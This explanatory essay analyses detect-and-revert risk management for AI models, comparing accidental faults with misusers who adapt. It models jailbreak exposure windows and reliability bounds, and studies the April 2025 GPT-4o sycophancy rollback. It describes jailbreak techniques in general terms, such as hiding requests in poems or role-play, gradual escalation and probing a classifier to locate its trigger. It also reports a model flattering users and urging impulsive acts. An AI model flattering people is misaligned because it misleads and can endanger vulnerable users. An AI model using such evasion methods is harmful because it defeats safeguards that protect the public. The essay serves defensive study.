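# Detecting and reverting AI failures: accidental faults compared with misusers who adapt

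## Accidental faults, deliberate misuse and the idea of detect-and-revert

Detect-and-revert is a way of managing the risks of a system after its release. The developer monitors the system for failures and, when it detects one, repairs the fault or goes back to an earlier version. The other way is to show before release that the failure will not happen. Developers of AI models usually do some of each.

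The practice comes from ordinary software. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large online services, describes a common form of it. Engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version for a limited time and compare it with the old one. Test environments never quite match real use, so some defects will reach users however good the tests are. In Google's example, a defect makes 20% of the requests sent to the new version fail. If that version gets only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and the engineers can roll back before the defect affects the rest. Without an earlier version to return to, they must find the defect and write a fix while users are still hitting it.

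AI developers have adopted this approach. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "iterative deployment", learning from real use as models are released step by step, among the company's safety principles. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example, in which staff saw failures that existing tests had missed during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. They paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company concluded that testing before release needs to be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

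A developer has several ways to undo a failure. A patch changes the model or the measures around it so that the observed failure stops. A rollback restores an earlier version, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Withdrawal cuts off access for some users or for everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early AI incident framework modelled on cybersecurity practice, adds milder steps such as limiting how many answers a user can get per hour.

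### What people mean by a random fault

People use the phrase "random fault" for three different things.

Hardware can fail by chance, as when a memory chip wears out or radiation disturbs it. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a standard definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. The usual repair is to replace the part. The new part will also fail eventually, and engineers can estimate how often such failures occur.

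Design defects, by contrast, cause systematic failures. Morgan quotes a definition of a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the procedures can eliminate. A payroll program that mishandles 29 February does so every time a user enters that date, so chance affects only whether someone enters it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call such a fault dormant until some input activates it. How often that happens depends on the usage profile, which is how often the system receives each kind of input. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committees that wrote the safety standards left systematic failures out of their failure-rate calculations because they thought a change could fix such a failure permanently.

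Language models add chance variation in the answers themselves. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer nine hundred times and a bad one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with what they call the elicitation probability: the probability that a sampled answer to a given query shows some unwanted behaviour. They found many queries for which it was below 1% but above zero. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ*, and the model answers each of *n* queries once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

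1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*).

If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a fault, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while ten million queries are practically certain to reveal it. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, but deployed models process billions a day, so a model can pass its tests and still fail in public. A patch for such a fault may only make the bad answer rarer.

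All three count as accidental faults here, meaning defects that users run into without seeking them and that do not change in response to the fix. Replacing a worn-out chip, for example, does not change how the next one wears out. This is also why a program can become more reliable as its developers remove bugs one at a time.

### Someone who looks for the fault

An adaptive misuser is a person or group that seeks harmful help from a model and changes method when something stops them. Computer security has dealt with such opponents for decades. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham wrote about the protocols that protect cash machines and pay television, where an opponent may alter any message. They compared designing these protocols to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with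 the ordinary problem of programming Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, similarly distinguishes reliable software, which has to withstand random errors and mistakes, from secure software, which has to withstand an intelligent adversary who keeps trying.

Pay television shows how such an adversary responds to a remedy. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster disabled the customer's decoder card with a message sent over the air. Anderson and Needham describe how attackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this message. In a later case, someone obtained a cryptographic key that could reactivate disabled cards. Attacks on pay television cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

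The same flaw may underlie both accidental failures and deliberate misuse. Avižienis and colleagues point out that attackers typically exploit ordinary software mistakes made without malice. But a misuser who knows about a flaw can trigger it at will, even if only one user in 100,000 would meet it by accident. A misuser can also take advantage of chance variation by repeating a request. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts against adversaries who do not adapt, so it is unclear how well the method would work for people who learn from each refusal.

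For the same reason, good behaviour in everyday use is weak evidence that a system will resist misuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests the same systems with and without deliberate attacks, treats behaviour in everyday use and resistance to attack as related but separate properties. Two systems with similar scores on ordinary prompts can differ substantially in how easily an attacker gets round their protections.

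### Safeguards and the ways around them

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they also monitor use and ban accounts. They also use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering these measures so that if one fails, the others can still work. It also reports that in tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

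A safeguard that blocked every request would stop all misuse, but nobody would want to use the model. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a chemistry student's question about cleaning products, is a false positive. Developers therefore have to limit how strict safeguards are. This limit also applies to patches, because a hasty patch may block many harmless requests along with the misuser's.

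A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works for the vast majority of requests in a field such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that this in effect turns the model into one with no safeguards. A universal jailbreak makes misuse easier because the finder can reuse it for later questions and share it with other people. To find jailbreaks first, developers hire or invite people, called red teams, to break the safeguards so that the weaknesses can be fixed. Attackers have the easier task because they need to find only one weakness. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, describes attackers as varied and searching for the weakest link.

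Some developers and researchers want to go beyond a list of tests and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through one and counts the patching of newly found jailbreaks among the safeguards to be evaluated. Detect-and-revert can therefore be part of a formal claim that a model is safe enough to release.

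Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rapid Response* that no defence has proved invulnerable and that people have publicly broken even leading ones within hours of release. They therefore propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each class of them, rather than aim for a fixed system that resists every attack. They note that attackers may start from one jailbreak and keep modifying it as the defences change.

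### Four conditions

Detect-and-revert gives assurance only under certain conditions. Peng and colleagues discuss several for jailbreaks: the developer must find and respond to them in time, with a method that also blocks new variants, and a single failure must not do too much damage. Four conditions are enough to cover both accidental faults and misuse.

The first is that the failure is visible. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that set off a warning from those that don't, and only failures that set off a warning start the process. Accidental faults are easier to notice because the people they annoy tend to complain. A misuser who has obtained harmful help has good reason to keep quiet about it, and may disguise the requests to avoid monitoring.

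The fix also has to stay effective. Once a programmer has corrected how the payroll program handles 29 February, that date is no longer a problem, and employees will not look for another one that breaks the program. A misuser, however, can rephrase the request or change technique until the patch no longer applies.

Reverting also requires a safe state to return to. For a bad update, this is normally the previous version. If the fault has been there from the start, the developer may have to switch off a feature or withdraw the model, which hurts customers who depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend arranging fallback systems in advance. They also exclude models whose files anyone can download, since a developer cannot enforce restrictions on copies it does not control. A misuser may find a bypass that also works on the earlier version, in which case rolling back does not block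 it.

Finally, the harm done in the exposure window must be tolerable. This window runs from when a failure can first be exploited to when a fix is in force. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of normal service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. A day of minor failures may be acceptable where one catastrophic failure is not. The harm possible in the window depends on whether a harmful project needs weeks of help from the model or a few answers, as Peng and colleagues also point out. A misuser can choose the most damaging request and make it as soon as the window opens.

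### Four hundred incidents, and day five

Suppose a model holds 10 million conversations a day, and a fault affects 1 in 100,000 of them, causing 100 incidents a day. If the developer notices the fault, finds its cause and removes it after four days, the fault will have caused 400 incidents in total.

The total harm is limited, even though nobody proved beforehand that the model was free of this fault. The developer can lower that limit further. A repair in two days would have kept the total to 200 incidents. Sending only 5% of the traffic to the new version would have led to 5 incidents a day, or 20 in four days, though with so few cases the developer might well have taken longer to notice the fault.

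Now suppose that the same fault also let people bypass the safeguards, and that someone was using it. On day five it stops working, and this person starts looking for another bypass. Suppose the search takes six days, the developer takes four days to notice and fix the new bypass, as it did with the accidental fault, and the cycle then repeats. The exposure share, which is the fraction of time during which at least one working bypass is open, is then four days in every ten, or 40%. If people obtain 100 harmful answers on each open day, the total grows by 400 every ten days, or about 14,600 a year.

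These figures depend heavily on how long the search takes. If it takes 96 days, the exposure share drops to 4%. If the misuser has a second bypass ready before the first one closes, the share rises to 100% until the misuser runs out of bypasses. The figure of 100 accidents followed from the volume of ordinary traffic. The figure of 100 harmful answers a day is less certain, because a misuser chooses how many answers to take and may need only one.

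How long does the search take in practice, how soon do developers notice, and how much can a misuser do in the meantime? If the misuser starts again after every fix, can developers still rely on detect-and-revert for assurance?

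## Why fixing bugs one by one works, and what an attacker changes

For accidental faults, there is a mathematical reason to trust repair after release. Faults that often cause failures are found early and removed, so those that survive long use are mostly ones that rarely cause failures. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, used this to derive a limit on how often a program can fail after a given amount of use. The limit rests on a few assumptions, nearly all of which are false when someone looks for faults on purpose.

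### The most that a surviving fault can contribute

Suppose that a fault causes a failure in a fraction *r* of conversations, that users have held *T* conversations since release, and that the developer removes the fault the first time it causes a failure. The fault is still there only if it has not caused one yet. The probability of that is exp(−*rT*), which shrinks quickly as *r* or *T* grows. A fault that is gone causes no more failures, so the expected contribution of this fault to the failure rate from now on is

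*r* × exp(−*rT*).

If *r* is large, the developer has almost certainly removed the fault already. If *r* is very small, the fault has probably survived but hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies in between. The derivative of the expression is (1 − *rT*) × exp(−*rT*), which is zero when *r* = 1/*T*. At that point the contribution is 1/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718, and no other value of *r* gives a higher figure. If the program started with *N* faults, together they contribute at most

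*N*/(*eT*).

For a single fault and 10 million conversations, the figures are as follows.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per billion further conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 37 |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 9 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 1 |

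Fifty faults at the worst rate would together cause about 1,840 failures per billion conversations, or 1 in 540,000. After 100 million conversations, that limit would be ten times lower.

An engineer can calculate this bound from an estimate of *N* and a record of use, without knowing how often any particular fault causes failures. This matters because nobody knows that rate for a fault that hasn't been found. According to Bishop and Bloomfield, the bound appears to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental data. It is deliberately pessimistic because it treats every fault as if it had the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* assumes a more realistic spread of rates and gives a less pessimistic limit.

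The figure of 50 faults is only an illustration. For ordinary software, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of secret software vulnerabilities, cites rule-of-thumb estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code. A language model's behaviour does not come from lines of code that can be counted this way, so *N* is much harder to estimate. Still, the accidental faults that annoy many people come to light first, and each repair makes the product fail less often in ordinary use.

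### When the bound holds

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, state the conditions for the result. The developer must detect and correct any fault as soon as it causes a failure. Removing one fault must not change how often the others cause failures. The mix of inputs, or usage profile, must stay the same. They also assume that no two faults fail on the same input, so the program's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its faults.

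Real developers are slower than this. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before the developer corrects it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(*eT*). A 1980s study of IBM's mainframe operating systems found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. With *d* = 8, the bound in the example rises from 1 in 540,000 to 1 in 68,000, but it still falls as use accumulates.

Corrections can also introduce new faults. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) reports that such faults, and short-lived changes in use, make the failure rate jump and then decline again in a saw-tooth pattern. The bound should still hold over periods longer than these fluctuations.

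A lasting change in the usage profile is a bigger problem. Bishop gives field data for a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use. He suggests that the product may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point, and customers were perhaps using it in ways the trials had seldom covered. He also works through a tiny program with two branches of equal length. During testing, 99% of runs take one branch and 1% take the other. If later runs split evenly, the bound on the failure rate becomes 17 times higher, because half of them go through code that the tests barely touched.

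After enough use with the new profile, and if bugs are fixed promptly, the limit falls back to *N*/(*eT*). A change of customers therefore only delays the benefit of debugging.

### How a misuser breaks the assumptions

A misuser deliberately changes the usage profile, and does so again after each correction. In Bishop's two-branch program, sending every run down the neglected branch would raise the bound by a factor of about 34. Even that understates the problem, because Bishop's calculation assumes that the inputs reaching a piece of code are as likely to make it fail as they were before, which he says is open to challenge. For someone who already knows an input that fails, the failure rate is close to one in one, rather than 1 in 540,000.

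The bound also limits how often failures happen, not how many faults remain. Suppose each of the 50 faults causes a failure in one conversation in a billion. After 10 million conversations, users will probably have met at most one of them. The program fails once in 20 million conversations, far less than the bound allows, yet it still contains 49 or 50 faults. It works very well for ordinary users, but a misuser can still exploit almost all of the original faults.

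The corrections also don't stay independent of each other. Misusers switch to another jailbreak when the developer fixes one, so removing one fault makes failures from the others more frequent. Misusers also have no reason to report their successes, so *d* may be large. If a bypass has to work a thousand times before the developer notices, *Nd*/(*eT*) is a thousand times higher than *N*/(*eT*).

A misuser can also learn from the repair. With ordinary software, attackers compare the program before and after a patch to find the flaw it removed, then use that flaw against people who haven't installed the patch. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch it for everyone at once and keep the details private, but outsiders can still see which requests now fail. If one phrase in a prompt of 64 phrases triggers a new classifier, someone can find it in six trials by testing half of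 the remaining phrases each time. An account ban that comes days later reveals less than a refusal, but the misuser can keep using the bypass until then.

Rolling back to an older version can bring back its vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart describe vulnerabilities that disappeared from the latest version of a product when programmers rewrote the code, without anyone recognising them as vulnerabilities. They remain exploitable in older versions. Other holes in an old version are public knowledge, because the notes for later patches describe them. Many secure update systems refuse to install anything older than the version already on the device, because an attacker who could force a rollback could exploit the old holes again. Similarly, an AI developer that restores an earlier model or classifier to fix an accidental fault may reopen jailbreaks it had since closed, and misusers may have kept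 the prompts.

### The case that both sides gain equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson builds on Bishop and Bloomfield's work and starts from the same mathematics, but reaches a more encouraging conclusion. He argues that, in an ideal case, publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally.

He starts with a large program that has many bugs. Testers try inputs at random and fix the bugs they find. After a long period of testing, *t*, the chance that the next test will cause a security failure is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. An attacker who also tries inputs at random faces the same odds. If it took 10,000 hours of testing to reduce the program's failures to one every 10,000 hours, an attacker will need about 10,000 hours to find a way in.

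If every bug were seven times harder to find, for instance because the source code was hidden, a bug that used to turn up after 10 minutes would take over an hour. This would slow the attacker, but it would also have slowed the testers, so they would have removed fewer bugs. The two effects cancel, and the attacker would still need about as long as the testers have already spent. Conversely, better tools for finding jailbreaks would help misusers, but developers could use those tools for just as many hours and fix more vulnerabilities beforehand.

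Defenders do better than this if they can test under easier conditions than the attacker. If early testers can read the source code and the attacker cannot, the attacker's chance of success per attempt falls in proportion to how much harder testing is for the attacker. An AI developer has this advantage if its red team can inspect the model and its classifiers from inside. Anderson expects the advantage to be short-lived in commercial software, where dozens of employees may test for a year before tens of thousands of outside volunteers take over, because the volunteers' much greater effort soon matters more than the employees' better access. Those volunteers report what they find, whereas a misuser's searching improves the product only if the developer detects it.

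Anderson wrote in 2005, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, that people had taken his theorem for a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. Much of the 2002 paper, however, is about what makes the two differ. He compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who could all attack one bank while the sheriff's men had to defend every bank. But he also doubts how much concentrating their efforts helps attackers, because if flaws are scattered at random, no part of the system is more productive to search than any other.

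Anderson gives more weight to the number of rare bugs. If a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of random testing to find, an attacker who can use any of them will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 of them. Despite working a thousand times as long, the defender has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found the attacker's bug.

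Jailbreaks may resemble this case. A misuser can phrase a request in very many ways and needs only one that works. A patch that blocks a whole family of phrasings helps the defender far more than one that blocks a single prompt, because it removes many of the rare bugs at once.

Patching also may not use up the supply of security holes. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, examined vulnerability data for signs that software improves as people find and fix its flaws. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stays constant over long periods. Developers therefore can't take for granted that security holes will follow the *K*/*t* decline that engineers have seen for ordinary failures. The supply may still be shrinking, since slow improvement might look like a constant rate in such data.

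### How often two people find the same hole

How much a defender's red team hurts attackers depends on whether the two find the same holes. If they usually do, each hole the red team closes is likely to be one that some misuser was relying on.

Ablon and Bogart could study this because RAND obtained a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. The collection spanned 2002 to 2016, and the vulnerabilities were zero-days, meaning that no public patch existed for them. Other people discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the vulnerabilities in a typical year, 0.9% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw was found, but a quarter lasted a year and a half or less.

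*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap, with 12.7% of vulnerabilities independently rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system, and for both products over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The studies may differ partly because of who was searching. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits privately look for different flaws, and use different techniques, than people who intend to report what they find. If so, Ablon and Bogart's lower figure is the better estimate of how often a developer's bug hunt removes a flaw that an attacker planned to use.

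With either figure, an attacker with a few spare vulnerabilities is unlikely to lose them all within a year. If an attacker holds three and each has a 5.8% chance of becoming public in that time, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 5,000. With a 12.7% chance for each, it is about 1 in 490. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low overlap could mean either that holes are very hard to find or that they are so plentiful that people rarely find the same one. Closing a hole sets the attacker back a long way if holes are scarce, but if they are plentiful, another is usually available.

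These figures may not transfer directly to language models. The vulnerabilities in RAND's collection lasted for years partly because their owners kept them secret and the software ran on other people's computers. A misuser of a hosted model has to send every request through the developer's servers, where monitoring may catch it, and that should shorten the life of a jailbreak. However, developing a working exploit from a known vulnerability took a median of 22 days, while a jailbreak has no comparable stage because the prompt that gets the answer is already the exploit.

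### A race between two delays

The calculation with the six-day search generalises easily. Let *D* be the number of days that the developer takes to detect and fix a bypass once someone can use it. Let *A* be the number of days from that fix until misusers have the next working bypass. Each cycle lasts *A* + *D* days, and a bypass is open for *D* of them, so

exposure share = *D*/(*A* + *D*).

If the delays vary from one cycle to the next, the long-run share can be calculated from their averages. With *D* = 5 and *A* = 40, the share is 11%. It rises to 33% if the search takes 10 days and falls to 3% if it takes 160. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that dangerous jailbreaks would be usable one day in every five to ten, which is a share of 10% to 20%.

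The share depends only on the ratio of the two delays. Halving the response time from 5 days to 2.5 lowers it to 6%, as does doubling the search time from 40 days to 80. To keep the share at 1%, the search has to take 99 times as long as the response. Each new bypass would need to take about 16 months to find if the developer responds in five days, or a little over three months if it responds in one.

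The response can also take much longer than five days. Anderson recalls giving a vendor nine months to deal with a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent all nine arguing internally about which department was to blame.

The formula treats misusers as a single searcher who stops looking while a bypass is open, so it underestimates the exposure share. Suppose ten people search independently, each would take 40 days on average, and they share whatever they find. If each person's chance of success is the same every day, the first success comes after about four days on average, and the exposure share rises from 11% to 56%. The share is even higher if they keep searching while a bypass is open.

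An exposure share also measures only time, and even a share of 3% leaves open days for someone who needs a single answer.

### Does the search get longer or shorter?

The outcome depends on how *A* changes over many rounds. Anderson's *K*/*t* implies that *A* grows if misusers search at random, because their expected search time rises in proportion to the testing that defenders have already done. A developer that quadrupled its accumulated testing would raise *A* from 40 days to 160. Under Rescorla's constant rate, *A* would stay at 40 days. *A* could also fall if misusers improve with practice.

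Researchers in manufacturing and surgery have long described practice with a "progress curve", in which the time that a task takes falls as a power of the number of times people have done it. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, fitted such curves to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. They took the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province and measured the gaps between them. If *τ*₁ is the first gap, the *n*th gap followed roughly

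*τₙ* = *τ*₁ × *n*^(−*b*).

A larger *b* means faster escalation. If *b* is zero, the gaps stay the same, and if it is negative, they lengthen. The values for different provinces varied widely around 0.5. A version published in *Science* also covers terrorist groups elsewhere.

Suppose the search for a bypass followed the same curve, starting at 40 days with *b* = 0.5, while the developer still responded in five days.

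| Search | Length in days | Exposure share at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 11% |
| 4th | 20 | 20% |
| 16th | 10 | 33% |
| 100th | 4 | 56% |

The misusers would finish the sixteenth search within a year. The share of time with an open bypass would have tripled, even though the developer would have responded just as quickly every time.

The result is sensitive to *b*. In the Afghan data, provinces with a longer first gap tended to escalate faster. Johnson and colleagues fitted a line to those provinces, and it gives a *b* of only about 0.2 for a first gap of 40 days. With that value, the sixteenth search would take about 22 days, and the exposure share would be 18%.

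Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern as a race between an insurgency and a larger, slower army. They call the insurgency the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place, and the army the Blue King. The further ahead the insurgents are, the more often they succeed. If the army never adapts, the insurgents' lead grows with every event, and *b* is 1. If the army matches every advance at once, the lead stays near zero, and so does *b*. If each event is as likely to widen the lead as to narrow it, the typical lead after *n* events is proportional to the square root of *n*, so *b* is 0.5.

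On this account the defender's adaptation decides the outcome, and in the same data the defender sometimes did well. About half the provinces had too few fatal days to fit a curve, which Johnson and colleagues attribute to the army being ahead there. The published values of *b* therefore describe the places where insurgents were ahead. In Iraq the gaps between attacks began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge. Even in Afghanistan, later attacks tended to come somewhat after the curve predicted. A developer that improves its methods from one jailbreak to the next might keep *b* near zero or make it negative.

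The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* attributes it to growth, because a larger group attacks more often whether or not its members have become more skilled. The paper objects that nobody has specified how real events drive the abstract race between queen and king, and reports that data on the size of organisations support its own account. For jailbreaks, growth would mean more people joining the search, as in the example with ten searchers. A developer might then get further by disrupting the places where they share methods than by making each bypass harder to find. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) raises a different limitation, that both explanations deal only with timing. In its data, those who eventually succeeded also got better at the task between attempts. A misuser's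 later bypasses might therefore be more useful as well as quicker to find.

Curves of insurgent attacks show that opponents under pressure sometimes speed up, which a developer who estimates a fixed *A* would miss. They are not a forecast of AI misuse. Measurements of how much work testers needed to break leading models' safeguards in 2025 and 2026 are more direct evidence.

### Whether a last bypass exists

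In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced what it called a proof that no finite set of AI guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The argument, published by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI safeguards. Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

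*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) begins its argument with the set of all prompts that a developer's policy forbids. This set is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. For a large number *n*, only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*.

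A program could search every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until it finds a proof of the statement for some prompt *x*, then output *x*. The program is short because it only has to contain the number *n*, and writing down a million takes just 20 bits. If it found a proof, it would be a program of fewer than *n* bits that outputs *x*, contradicting the proof. So it never finds one, and there are true statements about forbidden prompts that no checker can verify.

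Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof alone. The proof concerns a statement about the length of programs that no checker can verify, but a classifier can block a prompt without knowing anything about program length. The theorem would apply equally to a safeguard that blocked every request, even though nobody could evade it.

The conclusion may well be right for other reasons, some of which Vassilev gives. People can hide a harmful request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of typed characters, or approach it gradually over a long conversation. He also points out that a request to show how people break the encryption banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A safeguard that must let the first two through will sometimes let the thief through as well. If a model accepts a limited length of text, the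 number of possible prompts is finite, but Vassilev notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all.

Even if a bypass always exists, misusers still have to find it. Vassilev says his proof doesn't show them how, and he argues that updating the safeguards makes their task harder because old prompts may stop working. In NIST's announcement he recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates and quick recovery, so that finding a new exploit eventually takes more resources than attackers have. That is a goal for *A*, the time needed to find the next bypass, which the theorem does not estimate. The theorem is compatible with an *A* of 10 days, which with a five-day response means an exposure share of 33%, and with an *A* of ten years, which means about 0.1%.

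## An accidental fault: the GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT‑4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. OpenAI published a brief explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

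### How the update came to flatter people

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since its launch in May 2024 to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, the company trains the model further by having it write answers to prompts, scoring those answers with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

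The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

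According to OpenAI, the new version not only complimented users but validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a milder example. A user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

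### Good test results and an overruled warning

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff talk to it, carried out safety tests, and gave it to a small number of users to compare it with the existing version. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines for the model included avoiding it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

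The update did well on the fixed questions and in the user trial. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had not asked them to check specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the user trial results and later called this the wrong decision.

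A bigger trial of the same kind might not have helped. In Google's example of a gradual release, a defect makes requests fail, so engineers can see it in the error rate. The GPT-4o update's defect was that it pleased users too much, and the trial measured how pleased they were, so a worse defect might have raised the update's score.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and read feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem.

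On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day. Users were therefore exposed to the fault for about five days, and OpenAI took roughly half that time to detect it.

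### How the case meets the four conditions

Users complained publicly straight away and shared absurd examples, but this version flattered them crudely enough to be annoying. A milder version of the same fault could last much longer, because a person who believes the flattery has little reason to report it. In March, before this update, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

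The rollback also stayed effective against the fault in that version. Nobody was looking for a way to bring the April behaviour back. Some users did want a warmer model, though, and when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many complained that they had lost a personality they had become attached to. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. The company could have refused these users despite their pressure, whereas a misuser who finds a new jailbreak does not need the developer's agreement.

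OpenAI had an earlier version to return to, so ChatGPT remained available throughout, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 when it was withdrawn in June 2026. But the earlier version was only somewhat less sycophantic. Altman had written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version that OpenAI restored. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI accepted this weaker sycophancy and adjusted the model's system prompt.

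It is harder to judge whether the harm was tolerable. Undeserved praise probably did most users little harm, but some were much more vulnerable. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same share of April's 500 million weekly users would be 350,000 people. The estimate is from a later model and does not show that ChatGPT caused their condition, but it gives a rough idea of how many vulnerable people a bad update could reach in five days.

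Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how many cases involved the version withdrawn in April, and some of the harm they describe happened under other versions. The five-day window is therefore a poor measure of how long users were exposed to sycophancy in general.

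### What the rollback left in place

A rollback changes only the answers people get afterwards, so this one could not help anyone who had already acted on a bad plan that ChatGPT had praised. It also did not remove the cause of the fault, which was that people often reward a model for agreeing with them.

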